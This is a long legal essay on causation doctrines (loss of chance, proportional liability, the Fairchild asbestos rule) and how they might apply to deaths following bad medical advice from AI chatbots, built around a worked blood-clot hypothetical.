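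In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a family doctor wrongly told a man that a lump under his arm was harmless. The delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. By three votes to two, the House of Lords rejected his claim for compensation for that reduction. Baroness Hale, in the majority, worried that if courts awarded 40% of the damages for a 40% chance, defendants would want to pay only 60% for a 60% chance, and many people who now receive full compensation would lose some of it.

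A more general criticism of the English position comes from Australia, where Hamer (1999) notes in *'Chance Would Be a Fine Thing'* that courts already award damages for the chance of future loss. If an injured person has a 40% chance of needing a $20,000 operation after the trial, the defendant pays $8,000. Judges usually explain this by saying that the future is uncertain while the past is fixed. However, the but-for test also requires a prediction, because the court has to imagine what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. Hamer therefore thinks that consistency favours partial damages under that test too.

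Simons would limit the comparison because, in the case of the operation, the claimant has already proved that the defendant injured them, and only the size of the loss is uncertain. That difference is real, but Hamer's argument still seems stronger for AI advice than for *Hotson*. What a user would have done after reading a different answer was never a physical fact like the state of the boy's blood vessels on the day he arrived, and no scan could have revealed it.

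### A new injury or a lower standard of proof

American courts have given two accounts of what the defendant is paying for. One is that the lost chance is itself the injury. In *Wollen v. DePaul Health Center* (1992), Missouri's Supreme Court imagined a cancer patient facing three unmarked doors, with death behind two and life behind the third. She would pay for the right to choose a door, so a doctor who takes that choice away has taken something valuable from her. On this account, the court need not relax the standard of proof, because the patient's family can easily show that the doctor probably reduced her chance of survival.

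The other account treats the death as the injury and makes an exception to the standard of proof. The family recovers even though causation is less likely than not, but the court reduces the damages to reflect the doubt. Simons prefers this account because it is more candid and because courts already make exceptions in other cases, such as the two merging fires.

Both accounts have trouble explaining where the doctrine stops. If a lost chance is an injury, then the 830 survivors in the blood-clot example were injured, and so is everyone a speeding driver endangers, even if the driver hits nobody. Most courts avoid this result by requiring that the harm actually happened, but that requirement is odd if the injury is the lost chance and not the harm. If the doctrine is an exception to the standard of proof, a court has to explain why dying patients get the exception and other claimants do not.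 Pressman thinks no one has given a good explanation, and proposes extending the doctrine to all of tort law.

The draft *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats the lost chance itself as the injury. Medical Economics reports that the Massachusetts court did the same, recognising loss of chance "not as a theory of causation, but as a theory of injury".

This choice matters under the Massachusetts wrongful death statute, which covers anyone who negligently "causes the death" of a person. A defendant who has only reduced a chance of survival can object that the statute does not mention chances. The court answered that the two kinds of claim were similar enough for the statute to cover both. Under a Massachusetts jury instruction, *Loss of Chance*, causing a death and causing the loss of a chance to survive are distinct injuries, and jurors may find the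 defendant liable for one or the other but not both.

How the law defines the injury also affects people who are still alive. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that a mole is harmless, and by the time a doctor finds the melanoma, her chance of surviving has fallen from 90% to 60%. If the injury is the lost chance, she has already suffered it and can sue now. If the injury is death, she can't yet sue over the risk of dying. A few courts, including Minnesota's in *Dickhoff v. Green* (2013), have let living patients claim for a lost chance, but most courts that have considered the question have refused.

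### How much the lost chance is worth

The *Matsuyama* court set out a formula that nearly all courts paying for lost chances use:

award = full damages × (chance of survival without the fault − chance of survival with the fault)

In the court's example, full damages for a death are $600,000, and negligence cuts the chance of survival from 45% to 15%. The family receives 30% of $600,000, or $180,000. Simons calls this the subtraction method.

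The legal scholar Robert Rhee argued in 2013 that the court's formula contains a mathematical mistake. Of 100 patients like the one in the court's example, 55 would die even with good care, the negligence would kill another 30, and 15 would survive. A family can sue only if its relative is among the 85 dead, and the negligence caused 30 of those deaths, or 35%. Rhee would therefore award each family 35% of $600,000, or about $212,000. These awards total $18 million, which is the full damages for 30 deaths at $600,000 each. The court's formula gives the 85 families only $15.3 million.

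The court used the chances as of the day of the negligence, when the patient might still have been one of the 15 survivors. By the time of the trial, everyone knows the patient was not. If we exclude the survivors from the calculation, the award becomes the full damages multiplied by the probability of causation.

Simons calls this the ratio method and argues for it too. He found no court that had compared the two methods. He suspects that judges copied subtraction from an influential 1981 article by Joseph King, whose main examples involved a doctor who destroyed the patient's whole chance. The two methods agree in such cases because there are no survivors to exclude. They also give similar results when most patients die. In *Herskovits*, subtraction gives 14% of full damages and the ratio gives 19%.

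Pressman explains that the draft Restatement keeps subtraction, despite Rhee's criticism, because subtraction fits the view that the injury is the lost chance. If that view is right, Rhee has not found an arithmetical error. Losing 30 percentage points of a chance of survival is worth 30% of a life, whether or not the person later dies. But then those who survive have lost the same thing as those who die, and should receive the same sum.

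Before applying either formula to the blood-clot example, a court would have to decide whether the doctrine covers it. Judges often describe loss of chance as a remedy for patients who would probably have died anyway, but the users in the example had a 91% chance of survival with sound advice and an 83% chance after the reassurance. In *Renzi v. Paredes*, decided on the same day as *Matsuyama*, Chief Justice Marshall (2008) extended the doctrine to a patient whose chance had fallen from better than even to less than even. That case is similar but does not settle the question, because the users' chance stayed above even. Simons argues that the 50% line rests on a confusion. A family needs the doctrine whenever the fault has not doubled the risk, and that can happen to someone who would very probably have lived.

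If the doctrine applies, the amount paid depends heavily on the formula. The table shows three ways of paying for the same lost chance when each death is valued at $1 million.

| Method | Payment to each | Number of recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, bereaved families only | $80,000 | 170 | $13.6 million |
| Subtraction, all users | $80,000 | 1,000 | $80 million |
| Ratio, bereaved families only | about $471,000 | 170 | $80 million |

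If only the bereaved can claim, the developer pays for just 17% of the $80 million loss under subtraction. That share always equals the users' risk of death, which is 17% here, so the developer pays for hardly any of the harm when deaths are rare.

For that reason the formula is a bigger problem for AI advice than for cancer care. Cancer specialists see many patients who are likely to die, but most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom will be fine. Suppose bad advice raises a user's risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1.9 in 10,000, and the user dies. The probability of causation is again 47%, and the ratio method still gives the family about $474,000, while subtraction gives it $90. A family with a 47% chance of having lost someone because of the developer's fault would reasonably regard $90 as far too little.

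Paying all 1,000 users brings the total up to $80 million, but $66.4 million of that would go to the 830 survivors. Simons uses a similar example of 100 patients to object that money that should have gone to the bereaved goes to people whom the negligence did not harm. Paying survivors would also be difficult in practice, because most would never learn that the advice had been bad. But Simons agrees that if courts are going to compensate for the risk at all, subtraction gives the right figure when a patient is alive at trial and might still die.

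Even with the better formula, loss of chance only partly removes the jump in damages at 50%, because courts normally use it for claims that fail the ordinary test and still award full damages to families whose claims pass.

### Is a health chatbot close enough to medicine?

American courts have almost always confined loss of chance to medical negligence, and the *Matsuyama* court expressly did so. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle* (1986), a product case, a contraceptive device had raised the risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%, according to Pressman. At the top of that range the probability of causation was 47%, the same as in the blood-clot example, but the claimant received nothing.

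The families suing OpenAI could be in an awkward position in a state that accepts loss of chance, because calling ChatGPT a product would make their case look more like *Marder*. OpenAI's own argument that ChatGPT is a service would make the company a little more like a doctor.

One reason courts give for the limit is that doctors undertake to improve their patients' chances. A patient goes to a doctor for the best odds available, so a doctor who carelessly worsens those odds has failed to provide what the patient came for. A driver has made no such promise to other people on the road. An AI developer can argue that it hasn't either, and can point to a disclaimer like OpenAI's.

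A statement that a chatbot is not a doctor should weigh against finding an undertaking, but it should not be decisive. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank escaped liability for a careless credit reference because it had given the reference "without responsibility". However, that case was about financial loss, and English legislation does not let a business use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. If a chatbot asks about a user's symptoms and then says they are "not something dangerous", as Winters alleges, it is doing much of what a doctor does in a first consultation. The argument for an undertaking is stronger still for a dedicated health product like ChatGPT Health.

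A better objection than the disclaimer is that the developer of a chatbot that only answers questions undertakes less than a doctor does. A doctor undertakes to act for the patient, by ordering a scan or chasing a test result, and loss-of-chance damages usually compensate patients when the doctor fails to do these things. Such a chatbot cannot order a scan. Its developer undertakes at most to give sound information, which is closer to what the publisher of a medical encyclopedia promises than to what a hospital does.

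Simons doubts that the undertaking matters anyway. A landlord may have a legal duty to protect tenants from attack without having volunteered for it. It is hard to see why a tenant's lost chance of safety should be worth less than a patient's lost chance of health. If Simons is right, a developer's disclaimer has little bearing on whether partial damages are appropriate.

Simons gives more weight to another reason for the limit, that medicine has good statistics. In *Matsuyama* an expert for the family testified that 60% to 80% of patients with stage 1 stomach cancer survive for five years, compared with 30% to 50% at stage 2 and under 4% at stage 4. The defence's expert gave broadly similar figures. The jury could choose a number from published ranges, which it could not have done if someone had slipped on an overwaxed supermarket floor. Pressman replies that courts should check the evidence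 in each case instead of excluding whole areas of law, since there are good statistics on some pesticides and poor ones on some diseases. Pressman's approach seems right, and it would at least let courts consider the evidence in a claim about a chatbot.

The claim might not get much further. Mortality statistics, such as the 5% and 25% death rates in the blood-clot example, help show how the decision affected the outcome, but not whether the advice changed the decision. That second question hardly arose in *Matsuyama*, because a patient who kept going back to his doctor with stomach pain would presumably have agreed to a test for it. In a chatbot case, it is one of the two links the claimant must prove, and cancer registries don't record how many people stay at home because of a chatbot's answer.

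Courts also worry about leaving a whole class of negligence without any remedy. Simons thinks this risk is much greater for doctors who treat very ill patients than for a boat owner who fails to carry a lifebelt. The boat owner can't count on escaping liability, because he doesn't know whether the next person to fall overboard will drown at once or stay afloat long enough for a lifebelt to help. An AI developer is in a similar position with its model as a whole, because some bad advice will more than double a user's risk and lead to full damages. But for a recurring fault that never quite doubles the risk, such as false reassurance about blood clots, the developer is more like the doctor.

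### Lost chances from bad professional advice

Outside medicine, English and Australian courts have long awarded damages for lost chances. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the organiser of a beauty contest failed to tell a semi-finalist in time about the last round, in which 12 women would win theatre engagements. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but the court upheld her damages for the lost chance. In *Sellars v Adelaide Petroleum* (1994), a company abandoned one deal because of misleading statements made during negotiations over another. The High Court of Australia upheld an award based on a 40% chance that the abandoned deal would have gone through. The company had to prove it was more likely than not that it had lost an opportunity of some value, but it did not have to prove that the deal would have gone through.

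Hamer lists several cases in which Australian courts applied the same approach to legal advisers who let a client's claim run out of time. He also reports that most of the High Court's judges were unenthusiastic about extending it to personal injury. He suggests that courts may apply stricter logic in commercial disputes because the parties are more evenly matched. The High Court eventually refused the extension in *Tabet v Gett* (2010), a case about a child with a brain tumour.

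The English case that matters most for AI advice is *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995). A law firm failed to warn a client that a purchase would leave it exposed to liabilities on old leases. With proper advice the client might have tried to renegotiate, and the seller might have agreed. The Court of Appeal held that the client had to prove it would more likely than not have tried to renegotiate. The client then had to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed, and the court would value that chance. The usual justification for the different tests is that claimants can give evidence about their own intentions, but cannot be expected to prove what somebody else would have done.

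This requirement makes the link between a chatbot's advice and the user's decision all or nothing. Suppose a chatbot gives a man the wrong deadline for suing over a $100,000 debt, and he misses the real one. If his claim had a 40% chance of success and he was 55% likely to have sued in time on sound advice, he receives $40,000, with no discount for the 45% chance that he would not have sued in time. If he was only 45% likely to have sued in time, he receives nothing. He would also have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, which is easier to establish against a solicitor. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Perry v Raleys* (2019) that courts should apply the requirement strictly. A retired miner lost his whole claim against his former solicitors because the trial judge did not believe that he would have made an honest claim for compensation if they had advised him properly.

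Given *Gregg v Scott*, English courts would not apply *Allied Maples* to a death from a blood clot, but the example shows what would happen if they did. Suppose chat logs show that the victim waited. There is then a 67% chance that sound advice would have sent him to hospital. Because that is more than 50%, the court would treat it as certain that he would have gone. The lost chance would be the whole difference between a 95% and a 75% chance of survival, worth $200,000 by subtraction. If the court instead valued both his going to hospital and his survival as chances, the award would be about $133,000. A stubborn man with only a 40% chance of going to hospital on sound advice would get nothing, even though the bad advice had cut his chance of survival by eight percentage points.

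The rule also seems harsher when the user has died. A living client can testify about what he would have done, as the miner tried to do. A dead user's family has only the chat logs and its own memories, and the developer can argue that both are consistent with a man who never intended to see a doctor.

American law is close to the reverse of English law on these questions. A client who sues a lawyer for losing a case must usually prove that the case would more likely than not have succeeded, and Pressman reports that few courts have extended loss of chance to lawyers. If a chatbot gives a user bad advice about both a tumour and a lawsuit, the user therefore has a better prospect of partial damages for the tumour than for the lawsuit in Massachusetts, while the opposite is true in England.

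## The case for liability in proportion to probability

Under proportional liability, a court would multiply the full loss by the probability that the fault caused it, whether a chatbot's bad advice concerned a tumour or a lawsuit.

This rule is broader than loss of chance because it applies to every kind of harm and defendant. It also reduces some awards, since a family that shows an 80% probability of causation receives 80% of its loss instead of all of it. The family claims for the death itself, which Pressman calls a "chance of caused loss", rather than for a "caused loss of chance".

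(Some lawyers use the term more widely. Oliphant (2016), in *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty*, counts loss of chance, liability for contributing to a risk and "market share" liability as forms of proportional liability, because each can lead to payment of part of the loss.)

In the blood-clot example, the payments add up to $80 million, the value of the 80 excess deaths. If all the families sue, that total stays the same however much the court learns about each victim.

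| What the court knows about each victim | Total under the ordinary test | Proportional payment to each family | Families paid | Proportional total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reassurance and the death | $0 | $470,588 | 170 | $80 million |
| Also whether the victim waited | $150 million | $533,333 | 150 | $80 million |
| Also whether the victim would have gone to hospital on sound advice | $100 million | $800,000 | 100 | $80 million |

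Under the ordinary test, the developer pays either nothing or nearly twice the value of the harm it caused, depending on whether the chat logs show who waited. Under proportional liability, better evidence gets the money to the right families without changing the total the developer pays. This is the rule's main attraction, though the total is correct only if the court's percentages are accurate.

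### Pressman's two reforms

Pressman pairs two proposals, which he calls Expansion and Symmetry. Expansion would extend partial damages from medicine to all other torts. Symmetry would apply partial damages when the probability of causation is above 50% as well as when it is below.

Two cases show what Symmetry would change. In *McBride v. United States* (1972), a hospital's failure to admit a heart patient raised his risk of death from 15% to between 30% and 35%. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), a swine flu vaccine multiplied a man's risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, by about 3.4. Both claimants recovered full damages. Under Pressman's formula, the ratio method, they would have received between 50% and 57% of full damages in *McBride* and 71% in *Manko*. Under Expansion, the unsuccessful claimant in *Marder*, the contraceptive case, would have received between 23% and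 47%.

Pressman argues that courts should award partial damages when the probability of causation is below 50% only if they also reduce damages when it is above 50%. Suppose one fault is followed by 100 deaths, each with a 40% probability that the fault caused it, and another fault by 100 deaths, each with a 60% probability. Together the faults caused about 100 deaths, worth $100 million at $1 million each. Under the ordinary test, the defendants pay nothing for the first group and $100 million for the second. Under proportional liability, they pay $40 million and $60 million. The total is $100 million under either rule, which matches the harm. But if courts award partial damages below 50% and full damages above it, as most loss-of-chance states do, the defendants pay $140 million. This seems a decisive objection to adopting only the first reform, at least for anyone who wants defendants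 to pay for the harm they cause and no more.

It does not show that both reforms are better than neither, and Pressman accepts that the two consistent systems can produce the same totals. He prefers proportional liability partly because each result fits the claimant's own situation and depends less on luck. This reason is only half convincing, because a partial award fits the evidence about a family but never what actually happened to it. His stronger reason is that the totals match only when a defendant's cases fall evenly on both sides of 50%, and some defendants know in advance that theirs will not.

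Simons opposes extending partial damages this far, partly because he thinks most defendants outside medicine cannot count on escaping liability. Pressman replies that some can, for example a company whose pesticide raises a cancer risk from 1% to 1.8%. He adds that, conversely, a defendant whose fault always more than doubles the risk repeatedly pays for more harm than it causes. The $150 million in the table above is an example.

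Simons also calls partial damages in every uncertain case "a cure worse than the disease", because courts would have to make expensive inquiries into unreliable numbers. Pressman doubts that the extra cost would be large, since a jury deciding whether a probability exceeds 50% probably has the relevant figures already. Pressman's argument fits *Manko*, where experts had estimated the risk. It is weaker on whether Scott Winters would have seen a doctor after a better answer, because a juror could believe that he probably would have without being able to choose between 60% and 85%.

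For cases with poor data, Pressman borrows a test from the law of damages. Courts do not require a claimant to prove the exact size of a loss to the usual standard, but they refuse to award speculative damages. Under his proposal, judges would return to the ordinary all-or-nothing test of causation if the percentages in a case were speculative. A claimant whose probability of causation was below 50% would therefore need solid figures to recover anything, and if it was above 50%, the defendant would need them to avoid paying in full.

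This safeguard is sensible, but it greatly reduces how much the proposal would help users of advisory systems. If nobody has good data on how a chatbot's answers change decisions, most of these cases would return to the ordinary test, and a family at 47% would still get nothing.

Pressman found only one court that had expressly adopted Symmetry, the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Scafidi v. Seiler* (1990), which applied it only to medical negligence claims by patients with an existing condition. Maryland's court, while rejecting loss of chance in *Fennell*, remarked that if a patient who lost a 49% chance of survival could recover 49% of the damages, one who lost a 51% chance "perhaps ought" to receive only 51%. Pressman hopes that pairing a reform that helps claimants with one that helps defendants will win wider support, but he does not know whether total damages would rise or fall. He also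 expects more settlements, because two sides arguing over whether a claim is worth 40% or 60% of the loss are closer together than they would be if the choice were all or nothing.

### Mass exposure and Agent Orange

The case for proportional liability is easier to make when one fault affects thousands of people. Rosenberg (1984) argued in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* that people exposed to products such as asbestos often could not prove causation under the ordinary standard of proof, and that trying claims one at a time cost so much that lawyers had little reason to take them. He proposed that manufacturers pay for the proportion of injuries attributable to their products, and that courts decide the claims together in class actions.

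The two parts of the proposal support each other. A court that hears the 170 blood-clot claims together can make one finding about the 80 excess deaths, whereas separate trials would need the same experts to testify 170 times. In a later article, *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg argued that deterrence is the strongest justification for risk-based claims, and perhaps the only one. This is a significant concession from a leading advocate because it suggests that the rule is justified more by what the defendant should pay than by what any one claimant deserves.

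Judge Jack Weinstein considered the idea in a 1984 opinion on Agent Orange, a dioxin-contaminated herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans had sued the manufacturers over cancers and other illnesses. Weinstein imagined an exposed population with 1,100 cancers where doctors would have expected 1,000. The probability that exposure caused any one patient's cancer is about 9%, so under the ordinary test the manufacturers would pay nothing for the 100 extra cancers. He thought a court hearing the whole group's claims together could sensibly award each patient damages in proportion to that probability.

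Weinstein never had to do this, because the manufacturers agreed to pay $180 million just before the trial was due to start. He approved the settlement despite serious doubts about whether the veterans could prove that Agent Orange had caused their illnesses. In 1985 he dismissed the claims of veterans who had left the class to sue separately, largely because they lacked such proof. The settlement fund paid for death and total disability regardless of how likely it was that the herbicide was responsible. About 52,000 veterans or their survivors received an average of about $3,800 each.

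Agent Orange is therefore a poor test of proportional liability. The veterans' difficulty was proving general causation, that the herbicide could cause their illnesses at all, and proportional liability cannot solve that. In Weinstein's example, each patient could claim 9% only because he assumed reliable evidence of 100 extra cancers. The case does show that a court can distribute money to a very large group without individual trials once the defendants have agreed on a sum.

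### Unknown defendants and unknown causes

Courts have gone furthest with partial payment in cases about DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed a rare cancer many years later. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and most daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let daughters of women who had taken the drug DES during pregnancy claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share, provided that the companies they sued together held a substantial share of the market. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills the claimant's mother took. New York's highest court rejected that defense in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It based liability on the risk that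 each company had created for the public as a whole, so even a company that could not have supplied a particular mother had to pay its share.

Market-share liability solves the problem of not knowing which defendant caused the harm. The cancer was so rare in young women not exposed to DES that the drug was almost certainly the cause, so the money went to people whom some manufacturer had injured. With AI advice, the user's account normally identifies the developer, and the doubt is whether the advice or something else caused the harm. If the developer in the blood-clot example is the only defendant, its market share is 100%, which does not separate the 80 excess deaths from the other 90. The approach might help someone who consulted several chatbots and cannot remember which one gave the bad answer, but that is probably uncommon.

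Shavell's economic model in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (1983) separates doubt about which wrongdoer injured the claimant from doubt about whether any wrongdoer did, and Oliphant explains why the two differ in fairness. In the first kind of case, Oliphant finds the reasons for liability close to overwhelming, because otherwise a proven victim of wrongdoing would get nothing just because several people had done wrong. The House of Lords divided liability by share of risk in a case of this kind, *Barker v Corus*, in 2006. The reasons are weaker when the claimant may have suffered only from a background risk. Oliphant would impose full liability where the reasons are strongest, partial liability in the middle cases and none where the reasons are weakest.

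Oliphant's scheme separates the reasons for making a defendant pay from the reasons for compensating a claimant, which is useful for AI. In the blood-clot example, the developer has certainly caused deaths, although nobody knows whose, and that is a fairly strong reason to make it pay. Each family can show only that its relative was exposed to a wrongful risk, which is a weaker reason for that family to receive the money. Partial damages seem a reasonable way to reflect both reasons. The case for them is weaker when a chatbot gives one strange answer to one user who then dies, because the fault may have harmed nobody.

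### Dutch employers and British nuclear workers

The Dutch Supreme Court upheld proportional damages in *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006). An employee who smoked and had breathed asbestos at work developed lung cancer. An expert put the probability that the asbestos had caused it at 55%, and the court upheld an award of 55% of the loss. An English or American court applying the ordinary test to the same figure would have awarded full damages. The Dutch court allowed judges to dismiss a claim if the probability was very small, and to award full damages if it was very large.

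Four years later, the same court became more cautious in *Fortis v Bourgonje* (2010), a case about advice. A bank had not adequately warned a client about the risk of a portfolio concentrated in one company's shares, and it was unclear whether he would have acted on a proper warning. The Supreme Court overturned a proportional award and told judges to use the rule with restraint, because it can make people pay for harm they did not cause. A Dutch claim over a chatbot's medical advice would concern harm to health, as in *Karamus*, but the uncertainty would be about what someone would have done after better advice, as in *Fortis*.

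Britain's nuclear industry has based compensation on the probability of causation for more than 40 years. British Nuclear Fuels and its unions set up a scheme in November 1982, after families of workers who had died of cancer brought lawsuits, some of which lasted more than five years. According to the Central Trade Union Committee's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026), assessors use a worker's recorded radiation dose to estimate the probability that it caused the disease. Payments start at a probability of 20% and have traditionally fallen into four bands. The unions have also negotiated "generosity" factors that tilt the assessment in the worker's favour.

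| Probability of causation | Share of full compensation |
|---|---|
| 20% to just under 30% | 25% |
| 30% to just under 40% | 50% |
| 40% to just under 50% | 75% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

These bands are more generous than proportional liability. If the developer in the blood-clot example used them, each family at 47% would receive $750,000 and the total would be $127.5 million. If the logs showed who had waited, 150 families would receive the full $1 million. The scheme is therefore closer to a loss-of-chance system that keeps full damages above 50%, and it has the flaw Pressman identifies in such systems. Employers may still find the scheme worthwhile if it saves them enough in legal costs.

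The United States uses the same kind of estimate to compensate its nuclear weapons workers, but it does not vary the payment with the probability. The formula in the CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* divides the added risk from radiation by the total risk, as in the blood-clot example. A worker qualifies for a fixed sum only if the result reaches 50%, though officials use the top of the estimate's uncertainty range, which favors workers. The IAEA's *Methods for estimating the probability of cancer from occupational radiation exposure* (1996) reported that existing schemes generally paid when radiation was more likely than not to have caused the cancer.

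Most of these schemes kept an all-or-nothing threshold, even though they had dose records and decades of radiation research to draw on. That does not make graded payment a mistake, but the British scheme is weak evidence that it would work for advice. Its assessors start from a measured dose and a list of eligible diseases, whereas no instrument measures how strongly a conversation influenced someone.

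### Paying the wrong families

On the blood-clot figures, proportional liability pays about $42 million in total to the 90 families whose relatives would have died anyway, and underpays the other 80 families by the same amount. These errors cancel out in the total the developer pays, but that is little comfort to someone who believes in corrective justice.

The reply is that nobody can tell these families apart, and that the ordinary test also misdirects money. If the court knows who waited, the ordinary test fully compensates the 80 families whom the fault harmed, but it also gives $70 million to 70 families whom the fault did not harm. Proportional liability reduces that $70 million to about $37 million, but leaves the 80 harmed families about $37 million short. Which error is worse depends on whether one objects more to undeserved payments or to undercompensated victims.

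Another defence treats the payment as a kind of insurance. If the 170 families had to choose before learning anything more, many would prefer a certain $470,588 to a 47% chance of $1 million. Rosenberg similarly argues that handling claims collectively gives people the compensation and insurance they would rationally choose. But if insurance is the aim, it is hard to see why only people who received a bad answer should have it.

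Pelled (2021) argues in *All-or-Nothing, or Something* that corrective justice favours the ordinary standard, but that proportional liability gives people better incentives when the parties and the court are equally uncertain. When both parties know the truth but tell different stories, he prefers all-or-nothing liability because it rewards the more convincing account, which is usually the true one.

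On this analysis, the case for proportional liability is strongest when the user has died, because neither the family nor the developer knows what the user would have done after sound advice. A surviving user may know that he would have stayed at home. Pelled finds that either rule can be better when only one side has this information.

### Pricing weak claims

If courts award damages for any probability of causation, however small, a 2% chance that bad advice caused a $1 million loss is worth $20,000. Expert evidence could easily cost more than that. The provider of a popular chatbot could also face very many such claims, since many people who fall ill will have asked a chatbot about their symptoms.

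Gifford (2006) sees a broader problem with dropping proof of individual causation, which limits who can claim and who must pay as well as linking an injury to a defendant. Legislatures dropped that requirement in workers' compensation laws but replaced it with written limits on both claimants and payers. Gifford argues that courts borrowed the idea for mass product claims without including such limits. The British nuclear scheme supports this argument, as it covers only listed diseases, named employers and workers with a recorded dose.

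A minimum probability of causation would keep out the weakest claims, but it would also restore some of the immunity that proportional liability is supposed to remove. A 20% threshold like the British one excludes every fault that raises a risk by less than a quarter. If reassurance had raised the death rate in the blood-clot example from 9% to 10%, the probability of causation would be 10%, and the developer would pay nothing for ten extra deaths among every thousand users.

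Rosenberg's class actions handle the cost better because a court can set one percentage for everyone and spread the expense over thousands of claims. But the class members must have received much the same advice. Chatbot users with identical symptoms can get different answers depending on how they phrase the question and what they said earlier, so the court would first have to decide which conversations are similar enough to group together.

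## The case for full liability or a presumption once a raised risk is shown

Proportional liability requires an estimate of the probability that the fault caused the harm, and often no reliable estimate exists. Some courts have responded by making the wrongdoer bear the uncertainty. Once the claimant proves that the fault raised the risk of a harm and that the harm followed, the defendant pays in full. In some versions of this rule, the defendant can avoid liability by proving that the harm would have happened anyway.

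The argument for this approach is that a careless person often endangers someone and, by the same act, makes it impossible to find out what would have happened otherwise. Justice Rand of the Canadian Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Cook v Lewis* (1951). Two hunters had fired at almost the same moment, and nobody could tell which had shot a third man. Rand thought a hunter who had destroyed the victim's power of proof should have to clear himself. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned, unseen by anyone, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. The California Supreme Court made the motel's owners prove that a lifeguard would not have saved the father and son, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

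Bad advice fits this pattern well. The only sure way to learn whether a man with a blood clot would have gone to hospital on sound advice was to give him that advice, and the advisory system didn't. But the same is true whenever a nurse, surgeon or drug company fails to warn someone. Without some limit, accepting the argument would abolish the but-for test in every failure-to-warn case, and English judges have spent fifty years looking for that limit.

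### From brick dust to asbestos

The English line of cases starts with *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), which Lord Phillips recounts in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). McGhee worked in a hot brick kiln and developed dermatitis. His employer was at fault for not providing showers, but not for the brick dust itself. Without showers, he had to cycle home covered in dust and sweat. Doctors agreed that the ride home had added to his risk, but they could not say by how much, or whether he would have avoided the disease if he had washed at work. The House of Lords held the employer liable in full.

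One of the judges, Lord Salmon, argued that the ordinary test would give absurd results. If the lack of showers raised the risk of dermatitis from 52% to 90%, he thought, the employer would escape liability, but if it raised the risk from 48% to only 60%, the employer would have to pay. His arithmetic was wrong because he looked at the risk before anyone fell ill. Among workers who did fall ill, the probability of causation is 42% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the employer would escape liability in both. Lord Salmon could still have objected that, under the ordinary test, an employer escapes liability even when its fault gives dermatitis to 38 more workers in every hundred.

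The House of Lords refused to go further in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A premature baby had gone blind, and the cause could have been an overdose of oxygen that the hospital had carelessly given him or any of four natural conditions he had also had. The Court of Appeal had held the hospital liable because it had raised the risk. The House of Lords reversed, agreeing with a dissenting judge that failing to guard against one of five possible causes is no evidence that this one caused the injury. In *McGhee*, by contrast, everyone agreed that brick dust had caused the injury.

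In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords returned to *McGhee* to decide claims over mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos nearly always causes. One of the victims, Mr Matthews, had worked near asbestos for about four years at one company and for five or six weeks at another. Both companies admitted that they had wrongly exposed him. A trial judge awarded him damages, but the Court of Appeal overturned the award because he could not show which company's dust had started the tumour, and so failed the but-for test against both.

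The House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer who had not caused the disease, but thought that injustice "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". He limited the rule to cases where several employers were all at fault, where nothing except asbestos at work could realistically have caused the disease, and where the victim could not prove more because of the limits of science.

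### How liability grew after *Fairchild*

*Barker v Corus* (2006) concerned a man who had breathed asbestos while working for a company that later became insolvent, for the defendant, and for himself. The House of Lords applied *Fairchild* even though nobody else was at fault for his exposure while self-employed, but it reduced the award. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if employers are liable for creating a risk, each should pay only for its share of that risk. Mesothelioma can take decades to appear, and many employers have gone out of business by then, so victims or their families would often have lost much of their compensation under this rule.

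Parliament reversed this result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, anyone liable for a victim's mesothelioma is liable for the whole loss, whatever other exposure the victim had. The defendant can then try to recover a share from others who were responsible. The section applies only to mesothelioma.

In *Sienkiewicz*, these rules led to full liability on a low probability of causation. Enid Costello worked at a factory in Cheshire from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. Her employer had wrongly exposed her to small amounts of asbestos. The only other known source was asbestos in the air that everyone breathes. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an increase of about 18%.

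The probability of causation on these figures is 4.39/28.39, or about 15%. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the factory had not doubled the risk. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal, so the employer had to pay full damages for a death it had probably not caused.

Lord Phillips acknowledged that the law had "draconian consequences" for an employer responsible for only a small part of the exposure, but he thought Parliament had chosen them. He also doubted that the judge could have measured the increase in risk as precisely as 18%. He said the special rule was justified because scientists did not know enough about how mesothelioma develops for a court to rely on such figures, and that the case for the rule might disappear as they learned more.

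### Would the asbestos rule cover a chatbot?

According to Mandagere, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on AI suggests that "the scientific impossibility of showing the correct counterfactual", resulting from the autonomous or "black box" nature of AI, might lead courts to approach causation differently. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce sees no reason why the *Fairchild* approach could not apply to AI. But it also reports the Taskforce's view that causation is no harder to prove with AI than in other cases, which seems a poor basis for an exception.

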